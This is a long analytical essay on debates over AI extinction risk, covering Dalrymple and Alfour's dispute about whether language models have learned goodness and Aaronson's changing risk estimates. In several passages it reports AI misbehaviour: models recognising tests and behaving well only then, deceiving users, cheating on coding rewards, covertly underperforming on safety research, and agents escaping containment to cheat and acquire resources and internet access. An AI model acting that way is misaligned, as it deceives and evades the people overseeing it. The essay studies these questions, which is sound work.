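Anyone who tests a model's conduct assumes that it would act the same way outside the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of models, gives an example where it might not. When Anthropic ran its misalignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 0 percent of the time, but it had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Once a model recognizes a test, its conduct is no better evidence of its values than what it says. Its good conduct shows that it knows which behaviour the experimenters want, and a more capable model will generally know this better. The optimists' good results are therefore likely to become less informative as the stakes rise. Bad results don't have the same problem, unless a model misbehaves because it thinks the scenario is a game.

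Trends measured on small models can also mislead. Canale proves that if the total effort of controlling a model is a sum of terms that grow at different rates, a single curve fitted to small models will underestimate how fast the effort grows for large ones. For example, if one risk needs 100 × *N*^0.5 units of work and another needs *N*^1.5, where *N* is 1 for the smallest model, the first risk needs more work until *N* reaches 100, and the second needs more after that.

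| Size *N* | First risk | Second risk | Apparent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.49 |

A developer who studied only the smallest models would see almost nothing but the first risk, and would expect the work to grow about as fast as the square root of the model's size. In those models, the second risk accounts for only 1 percent of the work. Nobody knows whether real risks behave like this, and Canale makes no claim about which pattern holds for today's leading models. But the example is a reason not to extrapolate any of the trends in this section by several orders of magnitude, including the ones that look bad.

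Present models learned their concepts, their manners and apparently even their villainous personas from human writing, and a superintelligence might not share that origin. If later systems learn mainly by trial and error on tasks that no person can do, human characters may explain less of their behavior. Both the decent and the toxic sets of traits seen in present models may then matter less than whatever the tasks reward.

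Finally, none of these models was capable of taking over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares stress the difference between a machine whose mistakes people can survive and one whose mistakes they can't. One participant in the discussion under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* accepts this difference but argues that lessons from the first situation can still be useful in the second, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Many machines do, but mains voltage in Australia is about twice as high, and plenty of American appliances that worked for years at home burn out when someone plugs them in there. An engineer who knew how the appliance worked could have predicted that, but nobody yet understands language models so well.

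## The 2026 dispute over whether language models have learned what goodness is

David Dalrymple, the AI safety researcher known as davidad, thinks the best language models already understand goodness better than most people do. He directs a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funding body, and for years he took the danger of extinction very seriously. He defended his new view in *Dialogue*, a written conversation with Gabriel Alfour. Alfour wants people to coordinate on slowing AI down and thinks neither humans nor machines have discovered what goodness is.

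### A concept that different learners would share

Dalrymple says that the models have grasped "the natural abstraction" of what it means to be good. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different learners would each arrive at because the structure of the world makes it useful. Anyone who wants to predict what a forest will look like next year will do better by treating a trunk, its branches and its leaves as one thing that grows and dies together than by tracking every twig, so "tree" is probably a natural abstraction, while "things that Napoleon found funny" is not. According to *Reply To*, a post on LessWrong, a concept is more natural the more strongly it is favoured by the learning methods that can efficiently learn about our universe.

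Dalrymple took the phrase from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, who used the idea in *Alignment By Default*. Wentworth asked what would happen if companies kept adding data and keeping whatever seemed to work. A system trained only to predict might learn human values, since those values help predict what people do. Developers would then have the easier job of training it to pursue a concept it already had. Wentworth gave this approach about a 10 percent chance of producing aligned AI, but thought it might still be more promising than many of the more elaborate proposals.

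Goodness is a harder case than trees because trees would exist even if nobody cared about them, whereas our idea of justice may depend on instincts that evolution happened to give us. A model might be able to predict human writing with only a concept of what people call good. Alfour thinks models have learned only this, while Dalrymple thinks they have begun to learn what goodness is.

### Three stages of belief

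From 1999 to 2012, David Dalrymple (davidad) believed that a mind that was superhuman in every field would also be superhuman at morality. He discusses this history in a second published conversation with tutor vals (the pseudonym of a board member of a French AI safety centre), where he recalls writing on LessWrong that he wasn't worried about AI because minds naturally tend to value something like sophistication. The young Yudkowsky had been just as confident.

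Dalrymple changed his mind after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had strategic skill but no wisdom and only a very narrow aim, and the paperclip maximizer began to seem more coherent to him. AlphaZero, a later program that trained from scratch, became his standard example of ability without morality.

Dalrymple's present view, which he dates to 2025 and 2026, combines parts of his two earlier ones. He still accepts that a system can be capable without being moral, but he thinks the most efficient way to build a capable system involves learning almost every human concept, including moral ones, and then correcting those concepts by looking for more coherent explanations. He thinks this process passed a threshold somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, when models stopped merely copying human moral opinions. Developers still have to make a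 model act on what it understands, but he now expects that to be much easier than he once did.

Dalrymple and Aaronson both reject the practical form of the orthogonality thesis, but for different reasons. Aaronson starts from what learning does to people and hopes it will do something similar to machines. Dalrymple explains why this might happen in language models in particular, and his explanation doesn't extend to a system trained like AlphaZero. Aaronson claims only that intelligence and goodness are loosely related, while Dalrymple expects minds that reflect well to approach a single answer about what is good, one that doesn't depend on human beings. Aaronson has grown more worried about AI since 2023, while Dalrymple has grown much less worried.

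### Starting in the right basin

Dalrymple claims that today's models are in the right basin of attraction, though not that they are fully good. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place, much as rain that falls anywhere in a valley runs down to the same lake. If he is right, models that examine and improve themselves will tend to become better.

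Many pessimists think the basin is tiny, and he partly agrees. He estimates that specifying it would take gigabits of information, and he thinks it would be almost impossible to supply that much by designing rewards for a system that starts from nothing. But human literature contains the information, mixed with a lot of rubbish, and pretraining already extracts a fairly good explanation of what it means to be good or wise. Models then write improved training data for their successors, which he regards as a kind of self-improvement under way since 2024. He judges Opus 4.5, whose training relied heavily on feedback from AI, to be closer to goodness than OpenAI's o3, whose training relied more on human management and on tasks that a computer can check. This is thin evidence, because the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

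His definition of the basin also leaves out interference by developers, which happens all the time. It describes where a mind would go if it only reflected. The equation that illustrated reflection earlier, R(*v*) = (3*v* − *v*³) / 2, can show how much this omission might matter. On its own, it brings every mind that starts above 0 to a value of 1, which means complete devotion to human welfare. Suppose that after each round of reflection, training on a badly chosen reward also lowers *v* by a fixed amount.

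| Push per round | Mind starting at 0.1 | Mind starting at 0.3 | Mind starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ends at 1 | Ends at 1 | Stays at 1 |
| 0.1 | Falls below 0 | Ends at 0.88 | Ends at 0.88 |
| 0.2 | Falls below 0 | Falls below 0 | Falls below 0 |

A push of 0.1 moves the edge of the basin from 0 to about 0.21. A push of 0.2 removes the basin, so even a mind that starts out perfect goes bad. The decline is slow. The mind stays above 0.5 for 22 rounds and drops below 0 only in the 35th, so someone who watched only the early rounds might think it was stabilizing. The numbers are invented, but Dalrymple himself says that reinforcement learning on programming tasks brings out "a cheating personality" in models. His argument requires that pressure to stay weak compared with the pull of reflection, and nobody has measured either.

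### Whether anyone has found it

Alfour's main objection is that someone who had discovered goodness could tell us which constitutions are strictly better than others, what a being with power over everyone else should do, and how to settle the arguments over abortion and embryo selection, and that nobody can do this. Alfour says we reason fairly well about situations close to everyday experience, but our morals fail badly outside them.

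Dalrymple tried to answer some of these questions on the spot. He said that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive independently. Alfour replied that many people do see moral weight in those first weeks, and that survival outside the womb is an odd place to draw the line, since most babies would die without their parents. Alfour also doubted that inventing an incubator for three-month fetuses would change the moral question much, while Dalrymple thought it would. They reached a stalemate within a few messages. The exchange shows how little the concept has helped Dalrymple so far in persuading someone else, though it doesn't refute him, and he says he hasn't fully grasped the concept himself.

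Dalrymple compares goodness to the integral in calculus. People could find the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral, and he thinks we have likewise solved some easier moral problems, such as the rights to life and property and the rule of law. Alfour answers that if morality were like integration, we would have whole classes of solved problems and an agreed definition, whereas even the right to life has qualifications that nobody fully understands. Dalrymple also points out that physicists can't yet reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, and nobody concludes that there are no laws of physics. Disagreement is compatible with a truth that people haven't found, but the comparison with physics doesn't show that language models have found it.

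A commenter under *Dialogue* suggested testing whether models have learned what goodness is by asking them the same questions in different languages. Models may instead learn the morality of whichever school of thought dominates their training, and report that as goodness. The commenter says that some versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek have repeated Russia's position on the war in Ukraine when asked in Russian, and were more moralistic about drug use in that language. If a model's verdict depends on the language of the question, the model has probably learned several local moralities. Alfour similarly says that models' answers about what to do contradict one another and vary with the prompt.

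Dalrymple explains goodness in terms of Schelling points, which are answers that people choose when they must match one another without communicating. Two friends who get separated in a city, for example, might both go to the main station. Dalrymple believes that all consistent universes exist, that minds in some of them simulate others, and that a way of living is ethical if the largest coalition of such minds would choose to simulate it. Since the members can't threaten one another across universes, he expects them to settle on something that leaves nobody worse off and that values diversity. Andrew Critch, whose views Dalrymple considers the closest to his own, makes a related proposal in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, about the moral verdicts that a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on. A critic in the discussion of Critch's proposal objects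 that the result depends on how you phrase the question. A civilization that robs its neighbours could agree that "stealing is bad" is the expected answer, but think it more natural to ask separately about stealing from insiders and from outsiders, and then approve of robbing outsiders.

Even if the theory is true, people may not like what follows from it. Dalrymple does not want recognizably human systems to keep control of the long-term future, and says it would be a mistake to aim for this. One commenter on the second conversation called the theory a promissory note and asked whether the largest coalition is compatible with people flourishing in the near term.

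### Models that understand and still deceive

Alfour told Dalrymple that models regularly lie without any excuse. Dalrymple agreed that they often try to deceive their users, and admitted that they "do not robustly instantiate" the concept he says they have learned. He distinguishes between having learned a concept, acting on it by default, and acting on it even when someone is trying to prevent it. He says a student who understands differentiation can still get an exam question wrong, but will make different mistakes from a student who doesn't, and will improve faster with practice.

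The comparison to a calculus student explains errors better than lies, since a student who gets a derivative wrong was trying to get it right. One commenter objected that a model may know what good means and not care, like the pharmacist. The commenter also worried that well-meaning models could do harm as a group, for instance when one company's shipping agent buys from another agent that is running a scam.

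Dalrymple blames the deception on two things that developers could change. Companies often give models bullying instructions, full of capital letters and threats about critical errors, and train them to program by rewarding results, which teaches them to cheat. Later evidence partly supports him, since GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research also grew during reinforcement learning. But his explanation makes his view hard to test, because he can credit a model's good behaviour to its understanding and blame its bad behaviour on its training. He could make it testable by naming a training method that should reduce the lying and predicting by how much.

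### Whether the judge has been influenced

Dalrymple thinks existing benchmarks capture goodness badly, and that question-and-answer tests don't capture it at all. He says his confidence returned instead "as a result of talking to LLMs about it", and he believes that people with more than a thousand hours of such conversation can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours.

Alfour thinks those hours are the problem, because anyone, however clever, who spends long enough with a person, an ideology or a chatbot picks up its associations and tastes and starts to imagine its reactions when thinking alone. Dalrymple accepts much of this. He says he would have stayed away from models if he had cared only about his own judgement, and he wants some people to avoid them altogether. He once took a week off to talk to people before deciding whether to continue. His remedy is to insist on honesty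 and learn to notice increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour calls this advice harmful, because someone who no longer notices any deception may have reached the limit of what they can detect. Dalrymple replied that he still notices deceptions every day.

In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov argued that either the models have fooled Dalrymple, one of the people who best understood the danger, which is alarming, or Dalrymple is right and technical alignment is basically solved. Others suggested a middle position, that talking to models might provide real but limited evidence, which Dalrymple weighs too heavily for ordinary reasons. One person observed that economists tend to play down the horrors of capitalism and war enthusiasts those of war, although both know far more about their subjects than most people do. Another expected future AIs to differ from present ones in surprising ways, as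 if evolution had finished a well-behaved hindbrain and then added a prefrontal cortex. Vendrov conceded that the evidence probably won't settle the matter soon, so alignment researchers still have work to do.

### From 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He still considers the remaining risk unacceptable.

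Dropping from 45 percent to 6.5 percent takes strong evidence, because it lowers the odds from about 0.82 to about 0.07, a factor of 12. By Bayes' theorem, what Dalrymple saw must be about 12 times as likely if humanity is going to survive as it is if AI is going to kill everyone. Even if models were certain to seem this good when humanity is going to survive, they could have only about an 8 percent chance of seeming this good when AI is going to kill everyone. Alfour, who has argued that failures become harder to notice as models get better at meeting our expectations, would presumably put that chance much higher. If it were 50 percent, the same observations would lower Dalrymple's estimate only from 45 percent to about 29 percent. His conversations with models needn't supply the whole factor of 12, though, because he has other reasons for optimism, including that self-improvement has turned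 out to be gradual and that no single copy of a model has much advantage over the others.

The AI publication Transformer describes a wider change of mood. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety in December 2025, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Transformer attributes the change partly to two familiar points, that models absorb human values from text and that developers can improve their methods from one model to the next.

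The researchers it interviewed nevertheless think the hardest part is ahead. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models weren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agreed that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to start failing once models are far more capable than humans. He has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent if governments cooperated and invested heavily in safety. Dalrymple puts the risk at about the same level without assuming any of that effort. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it unless regulation forces them to, since they would have to make their systems millions of times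 safer to meet the standard we accept for nuclear reactors.

This reply works well against anyone who thinks the problem is solved, but less well against Dalrymple, who expects the models' understanding of goodness to deepen as they improve. Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt expect people's ability to check that understanding to get worse at the same time. Both could happen, in which case we might have good models and be unable to tell.

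### The disagreement over slowing down

Dalrymple and Alfour agree on more than their opening statements suggest. Neither would trust present models with critical systems, at least not without formal verification, a mathematical proof that software does what it should, and neither wants humanity to hand over its decisions. But Dalrymple predicts that the classic moral dilemmas will largely dissolve by 2032, while Alfour thinks it irresponsible to bet the future on a forecast so far removed from present conditions. Alfour would rather change one or two things at a time, check the results, and spend a twenty-year slowdown building institutions that can do this quickly.

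Dalrymple thinks it is too late for that. He would have preferred a pause in 2023, but openly available models are now close to being able to help with serious cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he wants good superintelligences as soon as possible to defend against them. He thinks it moderately likely that a good superintelligence would recommend Alfour's small steps. Alfour agrees that it might, but replies that nobody has one, while companies are already racing to build more powerful versions of systems that lie to their users. If Alfour is wrong, the world will wait longer for its defences and may suffer attacks that it could have stopped. But letting the models improve themselves faster will make them more dangerous if Dalrymple is wrong about what they have learned, and people will have less time to find out.

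## How far the doubts lower the probability of extinction

In March 2023 Aaronson put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 2 percent. MIRI's research leadership puts it above 90 percent if governments don't act. Doubts about the orthogonality thesis explain part of this gap, but Aaronson had other reasons for his low figure, and the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

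### What the 2 percent measures

The 2 percent figure comes from an earlier blog post in which Aaronson described his "Faust parameter", named after the scholar of German legend who trades his soul for knowledge. The parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he said it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger from AI. Mowshowitz then asked why he thought the probability was only 2 percent, although Aaronson had never said so.

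A person's Faust parameter is the highest risk of AI ruining the world that they would accept in exchange for the answers it might provide, which can differ from the risk they expect. Someone who thinks AI has a 40 percent chance of ruining the world can have a Faust parameter of 0.02, and would then refuse the bargain. According to Aaronson, Mowshowitz considered a 2 percent risk perfectly acceptable, or even low, but thought the actual danger was far greater. Tom Bouely, the commenter who had listed brilliant people who served bad ends, thought accepting even a 2 percent risk was insane. He asked whether Aaronson would bet his own children's lives at those odds. Aaronson replied that the answers gained from the bargain might let his children live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise have killed them.

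When Aaronson tried to answer Mowshowitz, he found that his probability depended heavily on the wording. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2 percent, because of nuclear war, climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. He also expected AI to play some part in any such catastrophe, because it would be part of everything people did. He compared this to the state of American democracy. Facebook's recommendation algorithm may have helped elect Donald Trump in 2016, but most people wouldn't call it the main cause. He imagined survivors of the end of civilization still arguing about how much AI had contributed.

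Aaronson narrowed the question to whether the race to build generative AI, which he dated from 2016 or 2017, would "play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity", and put the probability at about 2 percent. This figure excludes any catastrophe that leaves survivors, including one in which machines take power permanently and keep some people alive, which many pessimists would also call doom. Someone could therefore agree with Aaronson's estimate and still expect AI to do terrible harm.

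MIRI's figure is conditional on governments failing to respond, while Aaronson's allows for any response and for the possibility that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. If he thought there was an even chance that nobody would, his 2 percent would mean a 4 percent chance of extinction if somebody does. Differences in wording can explain a factor of about two, but not the gap between 2 percent and 90 percent.

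Two percent is also a lot, since it comes to 160 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and gives this as a reason for joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

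Aaronson weighed the 2 percent risk he estimated against a similar or perhaps higher chance that the AI race would play a central part in saving humanity. He concluded that AI research should go ahead "with extreme caution". But the two chances offset each other only if people must accept both or neither. If slower research would keep most of the chance of saving humanity and avoid much of the danger, even a 2 percent risk is a good reason to slow down.

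### What a human analogy can support

Aaronson doubted the practical form of the orthogonality thesis mainly because education seems to improve people's goals. He had told dankane that such analogies only lowered his estimate of the danger, but by enough that he couldn't say whether AI was more likely to destroy the world or to save it.

Dankane objected that human beings are one data point. It might persuade someone gloomy enough about civilization's other problems that AI was more likely to save the world than to destroy it, dankane granted. But Aaronson had put the chance of destruction at around 2 percent, and dankane didn't see how the analogy could give anyone "anywhere near 98% confidence". Aaronson didn't reply to this.

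Some invented numbers show how much force the objection has. They follow the steps of MIRI's argument. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that people build a superintelligence, a 0.8 chance that it pursues goals if they do, a 0.9 chance that those goals are bad, and a 0.9 chance that a superintelligence with bad goals kills everyone. The chance of extinction by this route is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.52.

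If Aaronson's arguments persuade someone to cut the chance of bad goals from 0.9 to 0.3 and leave everything else alone, the product drops to 17 percent. That is a large reduction, but the result is still more than eight times Aaronson's figure of 2 percent. To reach his figure, the chance of bad goals would have to fall to about 0.035.

| Chance of bad goals | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 90% | 52% |
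| 50% | 29% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 3.5% | 2% |

Let *q* be the probability that machines resemble people in this respect, and assume, generously, that knowledge would then guarantee good goals. If machines don't resemble people, the chance of bad goals stays at 0.9, so the overall chance is 0.9 × (1 − *q*). Someone who is two-thirds sure of the resemblance gets 0.3, and so a 17 percent chance of extinction. To get down to Aaronson's 2 percent, they would have to be about 96 percent sure. Aaronson had told dankane that he was far from confident, so his analogy can't have produced the 2 percent by itself.

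The weak point in the argument is the inference from people to machines. Even a fairly loose correlation between intelligence and goodness would be enough if it held among machines. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example about the Pretty Large Angle Thesis, an angle of about 73 degrees would lower the chance of worse-than-average values to 3.5 percent for a mind 6 standard deviations above average. But the history of human education doesn't justify being 96 percent sure that the correlation holds among machines.

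Another commenter, Michael M, agreed with many of the arguments against doom but thought that together they might lower its probability "by an order of magnitude", from something like 50 percent to 10. This is right if he meant the odds, which fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 9. The same arguments would bring a pessimist who started at 90 percent only to 50. Someone who ends up at 2 percent after the same reduction must have started at about 16. Dalrymple revised his estimate by a slightly larger factor in 2026, but he had started so high that he still ended up at 5 to 8 percent. So Aaronson's figure is probably low in good part because he started low.

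He does have doubts about the other steps. In 2023 he found it entirely plausible that AI would transform civilization in the form of tools that could no more plot against us than Windows 11 can. His suspicion in 2025 that self-replicating nanotechnology would run into practical bottlenecks bears on whether a hostile machine could kill everyone. Suppose he gave each of the steps other than bad goals a probability of 0.4, and kept 0.3 for bad goals:

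0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.019.

That gives 2 percent without requiring an extreme opinion about anything. It seems to be the best defence of his number, though he never offered it. Its weakness is that each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If a company has built a superintelligence that pursues its own goals, AI has advanced a great deal, and "it couldn't really kill us" is presumably less plausible than it sounds today. Almost any prediction will look unlikely if you divide it into enough steps and judge each as though the others hadn't happened.

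Quill, who had doubted that refugees from the Nazis were unusually moral, thought there wasn't enough data to assign probabilities. Quill found it hard to be confident that the risk was below 2 percent, or below almost any other figure, and thought that how much risk people saw mostly reflected the assumptions they started with. Quill still put the risk at "far higher than 2%", though far below certainty.

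### The bullies and the alien

Much of Aaronson's calm had nothing to do with probabilities. When friends kept asking why he wasn't more terrified, he called the question emotional and answered it on those terms.

Aaronson first restated the pessimists' view in simple terms. On this view, an alien may soon become vastly smarter than us, and it might be plotting to kill us. Even if it has always been friendly, it could be biding its time. Unless we can shackle it completely, we should destroy it before it destroys us. To Aaronson this sounded like the high-school bully who stuffs nerds into lockers, like Mao Zedong and Pol Pot, who sent intellectuals to work in the fields, and like antisemites throughout history. He had dropped out of high school and started college at 15, partly to get away from bullies. As an adult he had made a point of befriending people smarter than himself, and now,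 as he saw it, his friends were asking him to bully the AI.

Aaronson admits that Yudkowsky could easily list thirty differences between the two cases. One is that the mathematician Évariste Galois, though a genius, was far closer in intelligence to the average bully than to a superintelligence.

A more important difference is that pessimists fear a clever machine because it may also want something that leaves no room for people, which the orthogonality thesis allows. The boy in the locker, by contrast, wants roughly what the bully wants, such as friends and respect. Fear of a superintelligence does look like prejudice if you already believe that intelligence tends to bring good values, but otherwise it looks like ordinary caution about a powerful stranger. The analogy therefore can't support Aaronson's doubts about orthogonality, because only people who already have those doubts will find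 it convincing.

Dankane argued that deciding not to build a machine because you're unsure how it will turn out is less like bullying a nerd than like deciding not to have children. Aaronson accepted the distinction, but thought that preventing nerds from existing was bad too, and pointed out that the Nazis would still have been evil if they had only sterilized Jews. Dankane answered that sterilization is wrong because it takes away other people's freedom to have children, whereas a couple who choose not to have any have done nothing wrong.

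Later in the thread, Aaronson said he wholeheartedly believed that every person and company should have the right not to create a superintelligence. The pessimists go further and want to stop companies that are eager to create one. Doing so would give the companies' owners and staff a grievance, but it wouldn't bully the machine, which doesn't exist yet.

Another commenter, Anthony Sinclair, accused Aaronson of "Nerd Identity politics" and said that some nerds go on feeling like victims long after they have acquired billions of dollars and the power to change billions of lives. Aaronson asked whether Sinclair would tell people who had suffered other kinds of childhood trauma to get over it. A third commenter found Sinclair's wording disgusting but saw some truth in it. This commenter said that bullied children may later find comfort in dividing the world into nerds and jocks, and thought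 this tendency, which the commenter shared, was worth examining. None of this is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. But Sinclair had noticed that the companies building AI are much stronger than the people who want to restrain them, which the analogy obscures.

Aaronson wrote that if humans did end up in a losing war against an alien, he didn't yet know whether he would side with the humans, the alien, both or neither, and that he would "at least like to hear the alien's side of the story". The commenter Jordan pointed out that Yudkowsky had once felt much the same. In 1998 Yudkowsky had warned his readers, "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." He changed sides after he stopped believing that a superintelligence would automatically be moral. That makes sense, because we might owe loyalty to a wiser successor, but not to a paperclip maximizer.

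In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson returned to what we should want from our successors. He suggested that any thriving civilization might accept the Golden Rule, just as it would accept that 5 is a prime number. If he is wrong, and our AI descendants' morality turns out to be utterly alien, he finds it hard to have any preferences about the future they will live in. This is reasonable for the distant future, when they will be living with one another, but much less reasonable for the transition, because people can prefer that a machine not kill their children even if they don't understand its ethics.

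Hardly any of these doubts affect the probability of extinction. They affect how bad people expect extinction to be, and so how large a risk they will accept. Someone who half expects humanity to be replaced by something better may be comfortable with odds that would horrify someone who expects it to be replaced by paperclips.

### How much anyone can learn by thinking about it

Aaronson had told Yudkowsky that the crux of their disagreement was how little anyone can learn about future AI by sitting and thinking. If he is right, his own estimate of a 2 percent chance of extinction is also in doubt, because it implies a 98 percent chance that the AI race won't play a central part in ending humanity. In the same thread, Aaronson told an AI practitioner that he couldn't answer the pessimists by asserting "99% or whatever confidence" that their scenario wouldn't happen in his lifetime or his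 children's, because he had no such confidence. His estimate is consistent with that statement, but 98 percent is only about one percentage point below the confidence he said he lacked.

If thinking doesn't help much, you might look at similar cases, but then you have to decide which cases are similar. Aaronson's readers argued about this a couple of months later, after he recorded a podcast with the economist Robin Hanson. Seth Finkelstein complained that the case for doom is a series of extrapolations, and that its defenders can answer every criticism with "you can't prove it won't happen". A physicist calling himself ExPhysProf argued that nobody had ever met a superhuman intelligence outside science fiction, so there was no real evidence that one would end civilization. He said he could just as easily invent a story in which banning AI removed our last hope of dealing with climate change,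 and that both stories had "measure zero", meaning no probability worth counting.

Aaronson answered in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* that you can find "no evidence" for any new possibility if you count only past cases that are similar enough to it. Even after the Wright brothers flew, some people said that controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine was impossible. They knew about birds but had decided that birds were too different from machines to count. Aaronson thought we do have relevant examples for AI. Our species has displaced less intelligent ones, and technologically advanced societies have wiped out less advanced ones.

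The list is striking because he had recently cited human history as a reason for hope. His examples in March were the abolition of slavery and the defeat of the Nazis, but in May he cited conquest. All of these happened, and we can't tell from history which of them a superintelligence would resemble. His call for "radical uncertainty and urgently doing more research" is the conclusion that best suits this position, but it is hard to see how radical uncertainty leads to a probability as low as 2 percent.

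Some people would rather not put a number on the risk. In *The problem with P(doom)*, named after the usual term for such estimates, Harford (2026) makes fun of the habit of inventing a probability because the question has too many strands to hold in your head. One of his examples is Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade. Harford has a point, as two figures that MIRI quotes from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, show. Hinton suggested 10 percent over 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments, but said on another occasion that he thought the risk was more than 50 percent. Aaronson had admitted in his own post that any justification of his estimate would probably end in other made-up numbers.

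Even a made-up number can be useful in an argument. Aaronson's estimate of 2 percent gave dankane something to test, which saying only that he was "not terrified" would not have done. Anyone could see that his reasons were too weak to support that figure.

Yudkowsky's record is the best evidence that thinking about AI risk in advance can make progress. He warned about misaligned AI decades before any AI was worth worrying about, when Aaronson and most of his colleagues found the subject comically premature. Aaronson has since said that Yudkowsky deserves "eternal credit" for this, even if he is also wildly overconfident, but added that he might just have made a lucky bet. Aaronson has also noticed some correlation among experts between how worried they are and how accurately they predicted the current state of AI.

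This should raise our opinion of the worriers, though perhaps less than it first seems. Their correct predictions were mostly about how capable AI would become and some of the ways it would misbehave. Whether a superintelligence would settle on goals that exclude people is a separate question that remains untested. Starting early also did little to solve the problem. A commenter called matt argued in 2025 that a ten-year head start had produced nothing significant on alignment, since most useful work requires an AI to study. Aaronson agreed that it had been reasonable for him to ask the pessimists in 2008 what they wanted him to do about the problem. He added that Yudkowsky, by drawing rich people's attention to powerful AI, may have helped bring about the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI and so hastened what he feared.

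Another reader, Paul Topping, objected that the forecasts place future machines in a world that otherwise looks like the present, without the tools for controlling AI that people will have invented by then. He compared this to predicting that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred years while assuming that nobody gets better at deflecting asteroids. This is a fair criticism of any detailed scenario, but it assumes the tools will arrive in time.

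### What changed after 2023

Events have changed Aaronson's mind, as they should if he trusts them more than arguments. By May 2025, when he wrote about a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI systems had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria their developers judged them by. He thought any empirically minded person should be moving towards the pessimists' view, even without accepting all of it. He regretted that it had taken reality, along with good writing, to "bonk me over the head".

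He had also become less opposed to the orthogonality thesis. In 2023 he wrote that he rejected its practical version, but in 2025 he wrote that he didn't know whether an AI's goals were independent of its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". The day before his dialogue with Soares at LessOnline, he explained the thesis to a reader in human terms, as the belief that having a PhD doesn't make you any less likely to become a Nazi. He had agreed to the debate because he was still sceptical of the thesis's strong forms, but he called it a huge question with no obvious answer.

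He was firmer about what governments should do. He had once thought the pessimists' requests had no practical content, but now they were asking for more regulation of safety and transparency and more research on alignment, which he found very straightforward. He was also less willing to rule things out. He thought *AI 2027* was too fast, especially towards its end, but he couldn't rule out that within two years self-replicating AI agents would be loose on the internet, perhaps taking control of critical infrastructure and weapons.

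In March 2026 Aaronson saw *The AI Doc*, a documentary about whether AI will destroy the world. He summed up its message as telling people to enjoy their lives and have children if they want, but to demand that elected leaders make sure AI develops in a pro-human direction, because the companies can't get out of a race to the bottom by themselves (Aaronson, 2026). He said he would have a hard time improving on that. In 2023, while working for one of those companies, he had endorsed its chief executive's plan and hoped that society would hold the company to it.

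Of these posts, "The Age of Wonders and Terrors" (15 September 2026) shows Aaronson at his most alarmed. He recalls that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists said there would be plenty of warning if AI were ever going to take over the world. They said we would see agents break out of containment and conspire to hack websites "in fanatical pursuit of whatever strange goals they have", and see AI solve famous mathematical problems, and that would be the time to panic. He thinks both have now happened. He describes his position as the conservative, sceptical one of 2006, honestly updated, and writes it out as a scream several lines long. He no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers, and wonders at bedtime what sort of future his children can have.

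He compares himself to a Jew in Texas whose evangelical neighbours expect him to accept Christ after the Second Coming. He thinks this would suit him very well, since he would have to believe only once the evidence had arrived. In his view, people no longer have to believe in any arguments or extrapolations about AI doom, "only in the front-page news", even though the idea may sound like an apocalyptic religion.

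The front page is better evidence for some steps of the pessimists' case than for others. It leaves little doubt that AI is becoming extraordinarily capable, or that it can pursue an aim persistently against obstacles. On 16 September, a day after Aaronson's post, Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed the year since their book came out and described groups of AI agents that had worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. This behavior fits instrumental convergence well. But Aaronson had written in August that the agents that broke out were trying to cheat on tests, not pursuing strange goals of their own. Evidence of such goals, the warning sign that bears most directly on the orthogonality thesis, was still incomplete.

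The strangeness of an AI's mathematics also tells us very little about its goals. On 7 October Aaronson (2026) wrote about the 372 results that OpenAI had released the day before, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is that even approximate solutions to certain problems are hard to find. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove it for as long as he had known her. She found the proof almost impossible to read without an AI's help, and described one of its central constructions as "alien craziness". The proof might trouble people who expect a superintelligence to think like the people whose writing it learned from, but an AI can prove a theorem in a bizarre way and still have ordinary goals.

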